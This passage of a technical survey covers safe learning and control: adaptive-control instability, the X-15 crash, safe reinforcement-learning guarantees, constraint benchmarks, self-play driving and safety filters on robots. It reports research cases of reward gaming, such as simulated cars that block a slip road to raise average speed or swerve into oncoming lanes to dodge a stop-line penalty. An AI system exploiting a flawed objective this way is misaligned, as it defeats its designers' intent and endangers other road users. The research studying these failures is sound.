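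The gait was still right, so Vernade and colleagues tried a policy that chose joint angles instead of torques. A simple low-level controller computed the torques. With the controller's settings fixed, the robot did only slightly better after the change. When the controller adjusted them as the robot ran, the robot recovered.

The equation for one joint shows why so small an adjustment was enough. A joint behaves roughly like

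θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω²θ = u

where θ is the angle, θ′ and θ″ are its speed and acceleration, ζ is the damping coefficient, ω is the joint's natural frequency and u is the torque divided by the joint's inertia. If the low-level controller adds kθ′ to u, the damping term becomes (2ζω − k)θ′. Halving ζ removes ζω from that term, and setting k = −ζω puts it back. The adaptive controller had to find one number per joint, while the frozen policy had no way to change at all.

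The experiment measured running performance and set no safety limit, so we can't infer from it how often such a change would cause a departure from the safe envelope. In a braking car, the change leads directly to a departure, because a policy that learned on dry roads to brake just early enough will brake too late on slippery ones.

Adapting has risks too. Vernade and colleagues had to make the adjustments very small to prevent instability. They also changed how their controller measured its error, and they acknowledge that the usual theoretical guarantees no longer apply.

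### Exploration

A reinforcement learner has to try actions to find out what they do. In the Half-Cheetah experiment, the learner took random actions for its first 100 steps. After that, it drew each action at random from a range around the one it currently rated best.

The classical proofs that simple learners find the best policy assume that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. For a car, that includes accelerating towards a wall. Learners commonly meet this condition by choosing a random action a small fraction of the time. At ten decisions a second, a learner that does this on 1% of steps takes about six random actions a minute.

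More efficient methods explore deliberately. Under optimism in the face of uncertainty, the learner adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. This reduces the data needed, but it favours the actions whose safety is least certain. Designers can include safety in the cost function, but Vernade and colleagues point out that the controller may still violate safety limits while it learns. A penalty teaches the learner to avoid a breach only once it has data from one, unless the designers supply that information in advance.

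A frozen policy can stop exploring once training ends. If training took place in a simulator, the breaches happened there.

### A controller that destroys its own stability

Adaptive control changes far fewer numbers than reinforcement learning and often involves no deliberate exploration. In the standard version, the designer writes a reference model that describes how the machine should respond to commands. The error is the difference between the machine's response and the model's. To reduce it, the controller adjusts its gains, the multipliers that turn measurements and commands into control action. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the error times the signal that the gain multiplies.

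By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such schemes were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how many stages of lag lay between a command and its effect. Real machines always have faster dynamics that the designer's equations leave out, such as the slight flexing of a shaft. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) gave a simple example in which this omission made the system unstable.

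The plant, meaning the machine under control, had the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where s stands for the rate of change. The first factor is a slow response that takes about a second, and it is all that the designer's model included. The second factor is the part left out. It settles about 15 times as fast, so ignoring it looks reasonable.

The controller had two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output. Call the strength of the output feedback K. It began at 0.65. According to the designer's model, raising K only makes the machine respond faster, and no value is too high. With the fast part included, the behaviour depends on the polynomial

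s³ + 31s² + 259s + (229 + 458K)

By a standard test, the system becomes unstable when the last term exceeds 31 × 259 = 8,029, which happens at K ≈ 17. The controller therefore started with a roughly 26-fold margin.

Rohrs and colleagues then held the command constant and added a small sine wave to the output, with an amplitude of 0.5 and a frequency of a little over one cycle per second. The wave appeared in both the error and the measured signal. Because the controller adjusts its gain by multiplying the two, the adjustment contained the square of a sine, which is never negative and averages one half. If the wave has amplitude a in the error and c in the signal, and the two are in step, the gain moves by about ac/2 per second, in the same direction every cycle.

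In the simulation, the output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but the gain kept drifting until it passed the stability limit and the system began to oscillate out of control. A constant disturbance had the same effect, though it had to be larger to act as quickly. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. Halving the disturbance halves both a and c, so the drift takes four times as long.

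A wave of about 2.6 cycles per second caused a different problem. At that frequency, the plant's lag makes the correction push in the wrong direction, which increases the error. When Rohrs and colleagues put this wave into the command, the system became unstable even though its gains were still well inside the range that should have been safe.

The plant did not change during these runs. An engineer who monitored only the output would have seen little wrong until shortly before the failure, but one who also logged the gain would have seen it drift much earlier.

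A related failure is bursting. While a machine runs steadily, its signals contain too little information to determine the right gains, so the gains drift until the machine starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides enough information to correct them, the machine settles, and the drift begins again. Such a machine can run well for a long time between short bursts of oscillation that seem to have no cause. Keeping its signals informative all the time would help, but Vernade and colleagues note that this can conflict with holding the machine steady.

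### Later fixes

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. The journal that published the paper noted that it had already caused years of discussion, and printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it.

Engineers have since developed several remedies. A dead zone stops the adjustment when the error is small enough to be noise. Leakage keeps pulling the gains back towards default values, and projection holds them within fixed bounds. Normalisation makes the adjustments smaller when the signals are large. Rohrs and colleagues found that filtering the output or the error did not solve the problem.

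These remedies require some knowledge of what the original model left out. Capping K at 10 would stop it from drifting to 17, but the designer needs some idea of the fast dynamics to choose 10. To set a dead zone, the designer must estimate how large the disturbances can be. Vernade and colleagues note that leakage and projection can also leave a lasting error.

With such knowledge, theory can now cover cases where the early algorithms failed. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection to guarantee that linear machines are robust to unmodelled dynamics when sensors can measure their full state. Nguyen, of NASA, developed a modification that engineers can analyse with ordinary linear control tools, and used it to revisit Rohrs and colleagues' example.

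### The X-15 accident

Sixteen years before that example, an aircraft with an adaptive controller crashed. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, an American rocket-powered research plane, went out of control at 230,000 feet (70 km) while flying at nearly five times the speed of sound. It broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reanalysed the flight, the X-15's only fatal one, using reconstructed flight data and simulation.

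This was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system, the Honeywell MH-96, which adjusted gains and was not a neural network. The aircraft needed adjustable gains because it flew through air of very different densities. At 70 km the air has less than a ten-thousandth of its density at sea level, so a tail movement that does almost nothing there can have a violent effect lower down.

According to The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), the adaptive system set off a pitching oscillation as the X-15 fell into thicker air. The oscillation grew until aerodynamic forces tore the aircraft apart.

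The adaptive system was only part of the cause. Orr and colleagues also describe electrical and instrument failures, and oversights in the cockpit interface design. These affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion. The crash therefore shows an adaptive controller making matters worse when several other things had already gone wrong. It isn't a clean example of the instability that Rohrs and colleagues described, in which a steady disturbance slowly moves the gains.

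In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, and designed a replacement for it based on modern stability proofs. We can't judge how safe the MH-96 was from the wider programme's record, because many of the programme's 199 flights were in aircraft without one.

### What theory can guarantee during learning

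Recent theory offers guarantees that hold while a reinforcement learning system is still learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the strongest, which it describes as zero constraint violation throughout learning. The meaning of this guarantee depends on how the paper defines a violation.

Suppose a car's route has one stop line, and the designers allow at most a 10% chance of running it on any trip. In Li and colleagues' terms, a policy has zero violation if it keeps within that limit, so the car may still run the line on one trip in ten. The guarantee covers the average behaviour of each policy the learner uses, and it holds with a high probability that the designers choose, such as 99%.

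The basic method requires a policy that the designers already know is safer than the limit. Suppose it runs the line on 2% of trips. The learner proposes a better policy, but so far the data show only that the new policy's chance is at most 50%. Before each trip, the algorithm picks one of the two policies at random. If it picks the safe one with probability ψ, the overall chance of running the line is at most

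0.02ψ + 0.5(1 − ψ)

To keep this within 10%, ψ must be at least 0.4/0.48, or 83%, so the car tries the new policy on about one trip in six. If more data bring the upper estimate down to 15%, the minimum ψ falls to 38%. The algorithm uses upper estimates of reward, which lead it to explore, and upper estimates of cost, which keep that exploration within the allowance.

The proof requires this allowance because no policy could be safer than a limit of zero. Li and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best safe one, and one term in that bound grows with the inverse square of the margin between the starting policy's violation rate and the limit. If the starting policy runs the line on 9% of trips instead of 2%, that term is 64 times as large.

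If the designers know that a policy is safe but not exactly how safe, the algorithm begins with an estimation phase, in which it runs only that policy to measure how safe it is. For the stop line, with 100,000 trips planned and 99% confidence, Li and colleagues' formula gives at most about 22,000 trips for this phase. The algorithm never runs a policy that exceeds the limit.

If the designers know only that some safe policy exists, the learner has to find one. The learner may exceed the limit during the estimation phase, but the total excess is bounded. After that phase, every policy it uses meets the limit with high probability.

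Mestres and colleagues give a bound on breaches during training for continuous policies of the kind used on robots, but it requires a very large number of trial runs. They also cover a learner whose first policy is unsafe. Its excess over the limit shrinks with each update until it reaches the same small tolerance that applies after a safe start. If each update removes 1% of the remaining excess, 37% is left after 100 updates.

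| What the designers start with | During learning | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A safe policy with known costs (Li and colleagues) | Every policy meets the limit | Every policy meets the limit |
| A safe policy with unknown costs (Li and colleagues) | Every policy meets the limit, including in the estimation phase | Every policy meets the limit |
| Only the fact that a safe policy exists (Li and colleagues) | Policies may exceed the limit in the estimation phase, by a bounded total | Every policy meets the limit |
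| A safe first policy (Mestres and colleagues) | Policies may exceed the limit by a small tolerance | The same tolerance applies |
| An unsafe first policy (Mestres and colleagues) | The excess shrinks with each update | The same tolerance applies |

All five guarantees hold only with high probability and depend on further assumptions. Li and colleagues assume a finite set of states and actions, a fixed number of steps per trip, and costs that the learner can observe. Mestres and colleagues need smooth constraint functions, small enough updates, and estimates with a known bound on their bias.

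The amount of data required can also be impractical. When no safe policy is known, the number of trips that Li and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the fourth power of the trip's length and the square of the number of states. For a tiny problem with 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a margin of 0.08, this is roughly 80 billion trips, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

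### Why the first trial can't be safe without prior knowledge

Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee that a learner's first action is safe. For example, a machine might have two buttons, one safe and one that causes a breach. Before the first press, the learner has no information about which is which, so it must choose the same way whichever button is safe.

Suppose a controller must press one of two buttons, only one of which is safe. If it presses left with probability p, its chance of a breach is 1 − p when the left button is safe and p when the right button is safe. At least one of these is 50% or more. With ten buttons, only one of which is safe, the chance of a breach is at least 90% for at least one position of the safe button, however the controller chooses. More computing power doesn't help, because the controller has no information about which button is safe.

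Li and colleagues similarly argue that even when a safe policy exists, a learner that doesn't know which policy is safe is not protected. Doing nothing is not always safe either. A parked car can stay parked, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent option. Even for the car, the designers need prior knowledge to establish that staying parked is safe.

Every guarantee of a safe start therefore relies on knowledge from outside the learning process. For driving, Li and colleagues suggest a hand-written controller that prioritizes avoiding collisions and keeps to strict speed limits.

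That knowledge can go out of date. Li and colleagues' proofs assume that each action's outcome probabilities stay the same on every trip. If the designers checked their cautious controller only on dry roads, it may be unsafe on icy ones, but the algorithm would still use it as the safe choice.

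## Simulation experiments that count broken limits

In a simulator, a controller can run red lights without hurting anyone, and researchers can count every breach. They can also rerun the same scene with one thing changed, which is almost impossible on a road. But someone has to write the code that defines a breach, and a small difference in that code can change the count a great deal.

### Safety Gym

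OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a common set of tasks for comparing controllers under limits. In a typical task, a simulated robot drives to a goal, presses a button or pushes a box across a cluttered floor. The robot earns reward for progress, and a separate score tracks its contact with things it should avoid. The release included 18 environments, according to Packt Hub. OpenAI cared most about safety during learning because it expected researchers to start training robots in the real world.

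In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the constrained problem, with its limit on average cost, as the standard way to study safe exploration. They set the limit at 25 units of cost per episode and compared five algorithms. Two of these, PPO and TRPO, are general-purpose reinforcement learning methods that ignore cost. Two more are Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, which penalize cost with an adjustable weight. The fifth, CPO, is designed to stay close to the limit at every update.

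PPO and TRPO earned the most reward and went far over the limit. The Lagrangian versions finished close to it. CPO usually finished above it, because its neural-network version relies on approximations that its guarantee does not cover. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithms solved the simplest environments easily, but the hardest were too difficult for them.

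Even a robot that met the limit was not safe in the everyday sense. If each time step in contact with a hazard counts as one unit, a limit of 25 allows 25 such steps in every episode.

### Safe at the end of training, or throughout

Most researchers now use Safety Gymnasium, an updated version of the same idea. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) takes from it, a robot incurs cost by touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe region or going too fast. Tasks scale cost differently, so a cost of 25 may represent much worse behaviour in one task than in another.

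In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that trains controllers up to 200 times faster than comparable older benchmarks. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one, a spider-like robot must keep certain legs off the ground, with one more leg added at each level. The speed let them train each controller for 500 million steps and repeat most experiments ten times. None of the seven safe learning methods they tested was best on every task, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

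Tomilin and colleagues call a finished policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can pass even if its cost is far above 25 in many episodes.

A policy that is safe after training may also have been unsafe during it. Suppose training lasts 100,000 episodes, with an average cost of 60 in the first half and 20 in the second. The finished policy is within the limit, but the average over the whole run was 40. High cost during training does no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot each unit of cost could be a collision.

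Researchers measure safety during training in different ways. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training rounds in which the cost exceeded the limit, and how long each method took to get back under it. The count starts after the first 30% of training, so it leaves out the period when the learner has the least training data. *CAPSULE* (2026) runs ten test episodes after every update. These track how the policy changes but do not count breaches made while collecting training data. In its simulated hopping robot test, the Lagrangian version of TRPO broke the limits most often and earned more reward as a result.

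Many methods hover around the limit without settling below it. In a set of tasks with a limit of 25, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most algorithms had trouble reaching a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the boundary. The paper's own method did better in all but one task, but earned slightly less reward.

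*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found in experiments that a safety filter could greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training. The resulting policies performed as well as those from constrained learning methods, or better. But engineers have to build the filter before training starts.

### The car that would not merge

All these benchmarks assume that the designers wrote down the right reward and cost. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when the reward is slightly wrong and the controller gets better at maximising it. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulators (road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game), trained controllers on them and scored the results by the intended reward. To vary the controllers' ability, they changed the size of the neural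 networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

Their best-known case is a motorway with a slip road. Most of the cars follow a standard formula for human driving, and the learned controller sets the acceleration of the rest. It observes only the positions and speeds of the cars it controls and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. The designers wanted short journeys and gentle acceleration, but the flawed reward replaced journey time with the average speed of all the cars.

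Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down to let the few on the slip road merge.

A made-up example shows how average speed and average journey time can both go up. Suppose 20 cars each have 1 km to go, one of them on the slip road. If it merges, all 20 travel at 20 m/s and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25 m/s and take 40 seconds, and the average speed rises to 23.75 m/s. But if the stopped car waits ten minutes before driving its kilometre at 25 m/s, it takes 640 seconds, and the average journey time rises to 70 seconds.

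Training on the flawed reward led to lower true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also found that longer training in the Atari game raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, letting the controller choose its acceleration more finely left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one.

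Of the cases the researchers checked, only the merging case had a negative correlation between the flawed reward and the true reward, so a controller that pursued one could be expected to do badly on the other. In other cases the two rewards usually rose together, but some controllers still raised the flawed reward at the expense of the true one. Those cases are more worrying because designers would probably notice a reward that plainly conflicted with their goal.

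Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad controllers automatically, by comparing their actions with those of a small network that a person had judged acceptable. For the merging case, they tested three detectors on 23 controllers. The best detector ranked a bad controller as more suspicious than a good one 71% of the time and the worst did so 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

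These experiments measured lost reward and did not count broken rules. The simulator had no rule against stopping on a slip road, so a program that checked only for violations would have found nothing wrong.

### Gigaflow

Designers can also write traffic rules into the reward and train on large amounts of simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple did this with a simulator called Gigaflow and no recordings of human drivers. They trained the policy by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and the policy learns from all of their experience. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

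The reward gave points for reaching waypoints and keeping to the lane, and deducted them for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light. The main text also lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed description includes only red lights. Each simulated driver got its own random weights for most of these terms, so some drove cautiously and others were likely to run red lights. The policy received its own weights as an input but not those of other drivers, so it had to learn to cope with bad drivers. For testing, the researchers could set the weights to make it cautious.

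They also kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less, which limited the time a driver could save by running one. Drivers with a substantial penalty therefore never gained by doing so. The trained policy also waited at much longer lights in later tests. It has no memory of how long it has been waiting, so it treats the second minute at a red light the same as the first second.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks and attributed most of the remaining infractions to the benchmarks themselves. On routes in the CARLA simulator, 33% of infractions were traffic jams caused by CARLA's own cars, 20% involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road, and 16% came from imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights. In Waymax, a simulator that replays scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. In 42% of these,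 the car was already in a collision when the scene began, and in 56% the simulated traffic made the collision unavoidable. The researchers judged the policy at fault in the other five.

The benchmarks also weight violations differently. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. The score in the third benchmark, nuPlan, doesn't measure whether a car obeys red lights but does reward progress, so a car can score higher by running one.

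In a longer test in Gigaflow itself, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. For reference, the researchers note that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the test reduced the random disturbances and the policy was in effect driving among copies of itself, all weighted to put safety first. *SPACeR* (2025) raises a related objection to self-play in general, that policies trained this way can drift away from human habits and fail to coordinate safely with people.

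### Red lights and collisions on CARLA routes

In a closed-loop test, the controller's commands change what happens next, whereas an open-loop test only compares its commands with a recording. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) ran closed-loop tests on three sets of CARLA routes. They trained their policies by a method modelled on Gigaflow's, using a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. The table shows infractions per kilometre for Gigaflow's policy and for whichever of theirs was better at avoiding collisions.

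| Routes | Policy | Red lights run | Stop signs run | Collisions with vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | Tartu | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | Gigaflow | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| LAV | Tartu | 3.66 | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| LAV | Gigaflow | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | Tartu | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Longest6 | Gigaflow | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The two policies hit other vehicles at broadly similar rates, but on the Leaderboard routes the Tartu policy ran 220 times as many red lights per kilometre, a difference that collision counts alone would not have shown.

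Sisask and colleagues then inspected 110 of the red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the light had turned red after the car crossed the stop line but before it was fully inside the junction. CARLA counts this as running the light. Their own training simulator counted a violation only if the car touched the stop line while the light was red, so the policy had never been penalized for entering the junction this way.

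The other 16% were real evasions. The stop line in the training simulator covered only the lane entering the junction, and the policy had learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive around it. The test's penalty weights help explain why. The penalty was 1 point for crossing the stop line on red, and about 0.025 points per tenth of a second for driving directly against the direction of a lane. A detour of less than four seconds therefore lost fewer points than running the light.

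If those 110 cases are typical, evasions account for about 0.35 of the 2.20 violations per kilometre on the Leaderboard routes. Even 0.35 is 35 times Gigaflow's total.

This result complicates the idea that more capable controllers exploit their rewards more. Gigaflow's network is about ten times as large as the Tartu policy's and was trained on 9,500 years of driving instead of 57, yet it ran almost no red lights. Sisask and colleagues find the difference puzzling because, as far as they know, the two teams modelled lights and penalties in very similar ways. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because Gigaflow also trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, which were new to the Tartu policy.

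The stop-sign figures also need careful reading, because CARLA scored the policy on a rule it had not been given. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so the team chose not to penalise crossing either kind of line. Of the 117 violations they watched, 62% happened when there was nobody to give way to, 24% involved the car stopping for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

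To test whether the policy used the lines, they set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide unless one of them slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. When they hid the lines and ran the scenes again, the outcome changed in only one scene. The policy had learned to avoid the other car but seems not to have taken priority into account.

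### Tracing a violation to a component

Watching more than a hundred recordings by hand is slow, and a recording may not show which part of the system failed. If a car hits a pedestrian, perception may have missed the person, prediction may have got their path wrong, or the planner may have responded badly to correct information. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for the cause automatically through counterfactual replay. The program reruns the scene with one part of the system made perfect and checks whether the violation still happens.

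They built it for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, which passes messages between separate components. The simulator knows where everything is and where it will go, so it can supply perfect output in place of perception, prediction and localisation (the estimate of the car's own position). It can also move the car exactly along the planned path, which replaces the control component. Nobody has a perfect planner to substitute, so the program finds planning faults by elimination:

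1. It replaces all the other components at once. If the violation still happens, the fault lies in planning, and the program looks for the first planned path that breaks a rule.
2. If the violation disappears, it replaces the components one at a time, starting with perception, until one replacement prevents the violation.
3. It then searches for the last moment at which correcting that component would still have prevented the violation. Each rerun halves the range, so about ten are enough for 1,000 messages.

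Two runs of the same scene never match exactly, so the program pairs messages from moments when the car had nearly the same position, speed and acceleration.

Wan and colleagues tested the method on eight real bugs, most of which they reconstructed from fixes to Apollo's code. It identified the right component and the right message every time, taking between 2 and 17 minutes. An experienced researcher often needs half a day or more to understand one recorded drive. However, seven of the eight bugs were in planning, so a program that always chose the planner would have been right about the component seven times. The faults that the researchers inserted are a better test because they covered all five components. The method again identified the right component every time, and it missed the exact message only once, by less than a second.

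The method assumes that a single component causes each failure. Wan and colleagues defend this by arguing that if one bug shows up less than once in 18,000 miles, two at once must be far rarer. That is reasonable for unrelated bugs, but some causes are related. In the closed-lane example, the car entered the lane because its recognition was uncertain and the penalty was low. Perfect perception would have kept the car out, so the method would attribute the failure to perception. A higher penalty would also have kept it out, but the method can't test this because it has no better planner to substitute.

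It can also fail when either of two faults alone would have caused the crash. If perception misses a pedestrian and the brakes also respond too late, correcting one fault leaves the other, so no single replacement prevents the collision and the program identifies no cause.

The method also needs a system with separate components, because a single network that turns camera images into steering has no messages between components to replace. An investigator could still change the network's input, as Sisask and colleagues did when they hid the stop lines, but that identifies which input mattered, not which part of the network went wrong.

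### Why simulated rates are not road rates

Replays like these are the strongest evidence about causes that simulation offers. If two runs differ only in a hidden line or a corrected message, that change must explain any difference in the results beyond the normal variation between runs. These comparisons don't establish how often the violation would happen on real roads.

Sisask and colleagues report collisions in 0.61% of scenes when the Waymax simulator replays the original human driving. The scenes last roughly 8 to 14 seconds, so this would mean that people crash about every 22 to 38 minutes. Nearly all of these collisions must be artefacts, such as misplaced vehicle outlines or simulated cars that run into the recorded one. Gigaflow's rate on the same benchmark is lower, at 0.43%, but neither figure can be read as a crash rate.

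Even a perfect simulator would give the wrong overall rate if its mix of scenes differed from that on real roads. Suppose a controller runs 10% of partly hidden red lights and 0.1% of clearly visible ones. In a test where half the red lights are partly hidden, it runs about 5% of them. On roads where only one in a thousand is partly hidden, it runs about 0.11%, so the test's rate is about 46 times too high. A simulator with realistic sensors could measure the controller's failure rate for each kind of light, but we can only learn how common partly hidden lights are by observing real roads.

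## Tests on robots, aircraft and industrial plant

A real machine never quite matches its simulator. It may be heavier than its model, its sensors lag, and a serious mistake can break it. Hardware tests can show whether limits that held in simulation still hold under these conditions. But they are slow and risky, so most are short, and an expert usually stands ready to take over.

### Control barrier functions

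Many robot tests use a safety filter, which control engineers often build from a control barrier function. This function, h, depends on the machine's state and is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For example, for a robot joint with speed v and a speed limit of v_max, h = v_max − v.

It isn't enough to check that h is still positive, because a joint just below its top speed may be accelerating hard. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

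dh/dt ≥ −λh

Here λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Under this condition, h can fall quickly when the machine is far from the limit but cannot fall once the machine reaches it. A machine that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition never leaves the set.

For the speed limit, the condition becomes a ≤ λ(v_max − v), where a is the joint's acceleration. Suppose the top speed is 2 radians per second (rad/s) and λ is 10 per second. At 1.5 rad/s the joint may accelerate at up to 5 rad/s², and at 1.9 rad/s at only 1 rad/s². If the policy asks for 3 rad/s², the filter lets the command through at the lower speed and cuts it to 1 at the higher one. In general, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition:

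minimise (a − a_policy)² subject to a ≤ λ(v_max − v)

A limit on position needs earlier action, because a motor changes the joint's speed first and its position only afterwards. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use a condition that in its simplest form is

a ≤ −λv + (λ²/4)d

where d is the distance left before the joint reaches its stop. With λ = 10, a joint moving at 1 rad/s may hold its speed when the stop is 0.4 rad away, but may not accelerate. At 0.2 rad, it must already be braking at 5 rad/s². The condition keeps the joint in states from which it can still stop.

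Moving one joint of a robot pushes on the others, so the filter has to correct all of them together. It does this by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear limits. Muraccioli and colleagues ran the whole calculation 400 times a second on a humanoid with 19 joints, and each run took about 0.35 milliseconds.

### An arm and a humanoid, with and without a filter

Muraccioli and colleagues first tried their filter on a Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints, using a published policy trained without any safety limits. In ordinary use, with the arm moving back and forth between two points 200 mm apart, the filter added less than 0.5 mm of deviation. The researchers then replaced the reference posture from training with the manufacturer's default. The filter kept the arm within its limits after this change, whereas without it the arm went past a joint limit and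 triggered its emergency shutdown.

The second robot, a Unitree H1 humanoid, used a walking policy that had already been trained with constraints. Breaking a limit on torque or joint position in training could end the episode, which taught the policy to stay within the limits. The researchers tested two versions of the filter. One kept the motor torques as close as possible to the policy's, and the other did the same for the resulting accelerations. The table gives breaches per second on the real robot.

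| Limit | Policy alone | Filter matching torque | Filter matching acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version cut breaches by 92%, but 97% of that reduction was in torque breaches. Torque is the easiest limit to enforce because the filter sets it directly. A simple cap on each motor's torque should have removed the same breaches, but the hardware test did not include one for comparison.

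The filter worked much less well on joint speed. The policy's training had not covered speed limits, so the filter had more room to help, but one version reduced breaches by only a quarter and the other increased them. Each run lasted about a minute, so there were roughly 63 breaches without the filter, 48 with the first version and 79 with the second. Breaches probably cluster around footfalls, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

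The robot also had an easy task, which was to stay in place, though it drifted. To avoid damaging the robot, the researchers ran the harder tests in simulation, with 200 trials for each controller.

In one of these tests, the robot was commanded to walk fast. A trial ended when the robot fell or broke a limit by more than a small tolerance, or after 60 seconds. Without the filter, the policy lasted a median of 2.59 seconds, and every trial ended because a joint passed its limit or the robot hit itself. With the filter, the median rose to 2.96 or 3.10 seconds, and every trial ended in a fall.

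When the researchers let the unfiltered robot carry on after breaking its limits, it stayed up about as long as the filtered one, so the gain of about 20% doesn't mean that the filter made the robot steadier. The filter protected the robot's joints, but none of its constraints covered balance, and the robot still fell over. On rough ground, all the controllers lasted about 10 to 11 seconds. The filter therefore didn't measurably reduce performance, but these trials were too short to provide much evidence about long-term use.

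### When a filter fails

A filter predicts the effect of each command from a model of the machine, and the model may be wrong. The H1's official model differed from the real robot by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model by hand and added a program that estimates any remaining unexplained forces.

They also calculated that if the real acceleration differs from the prediction by up to δ, the joint's speed can exceed its limit by up to δ/λ. With δ = 2 rad/s² and λ = 10, that is 0.2 rad/s. Doubling λ would halve the overshoot, but the filter would then start braking half as far from a stop and need twice the deceleration. In simulation, where the model was almost exact, both versions of the filter eliminated breaches.

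Late sensing causes a similar failure. The program that estimates unexplained forces has to smooth out noise, so its estimates lag. When a foot hits the ground, the forces change faster than the estimate can follow. Muraccioli and colleagues think this lag contributed to the speed breaches on the real robot. The same problem affects any filter that depends on sensors. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its perception system reports an obstacle half a second late, the car covers 10 m before its filter can respond.

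Sometimes no action satisfies all the limits. In the earlier example, the joint 0.2 rad from its stop had to brake at 5 rad/s². If its motor can brake it at only 3 rad/s², the quadratic program has no solution. On the simulated rough ground, the rate of such failures was about 5% for the version that matched torque and 11% for the other. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two fallbacks. In one, each motor resisted its joint's motion. In the other, the robot went back to the unfiltered policy with capped torques. The choice made no clear difference to how long the robot stayed up, and neither fallback has the filter's guarantee. The researchers suggest that a future version could give up torque and speed limits before position and collision limits.

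### Limits built into training

Mestres and colleagues also ran learned policies on real robots, but they applied the smallest correction during training instead of using a filter. Their algorithm takes an ordinary policy update and, if it estimates that the update would break the safety constraint, replaces it with the closest update that satisfies the constraint.

Researchers trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl. While walking, the robot had to keep its hips at least 0.67 m high and lean no more than about 20 degrees to either side. While crawling, it had to keep its hips and head below 0.2 m. They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly between hover points while staying at least 0.1 m from obstacles, some of which moved towards it.

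In simulation, the new method had breaches in fewer episodes than PPO, which ignores them. In the squatting task, PPO with a penalty for breaches was about as safe as the new method when the penalty was the right size, but that size varied widely between tasks and the researchers could not know it in advance. In the drone task, PPO with penalties traded safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

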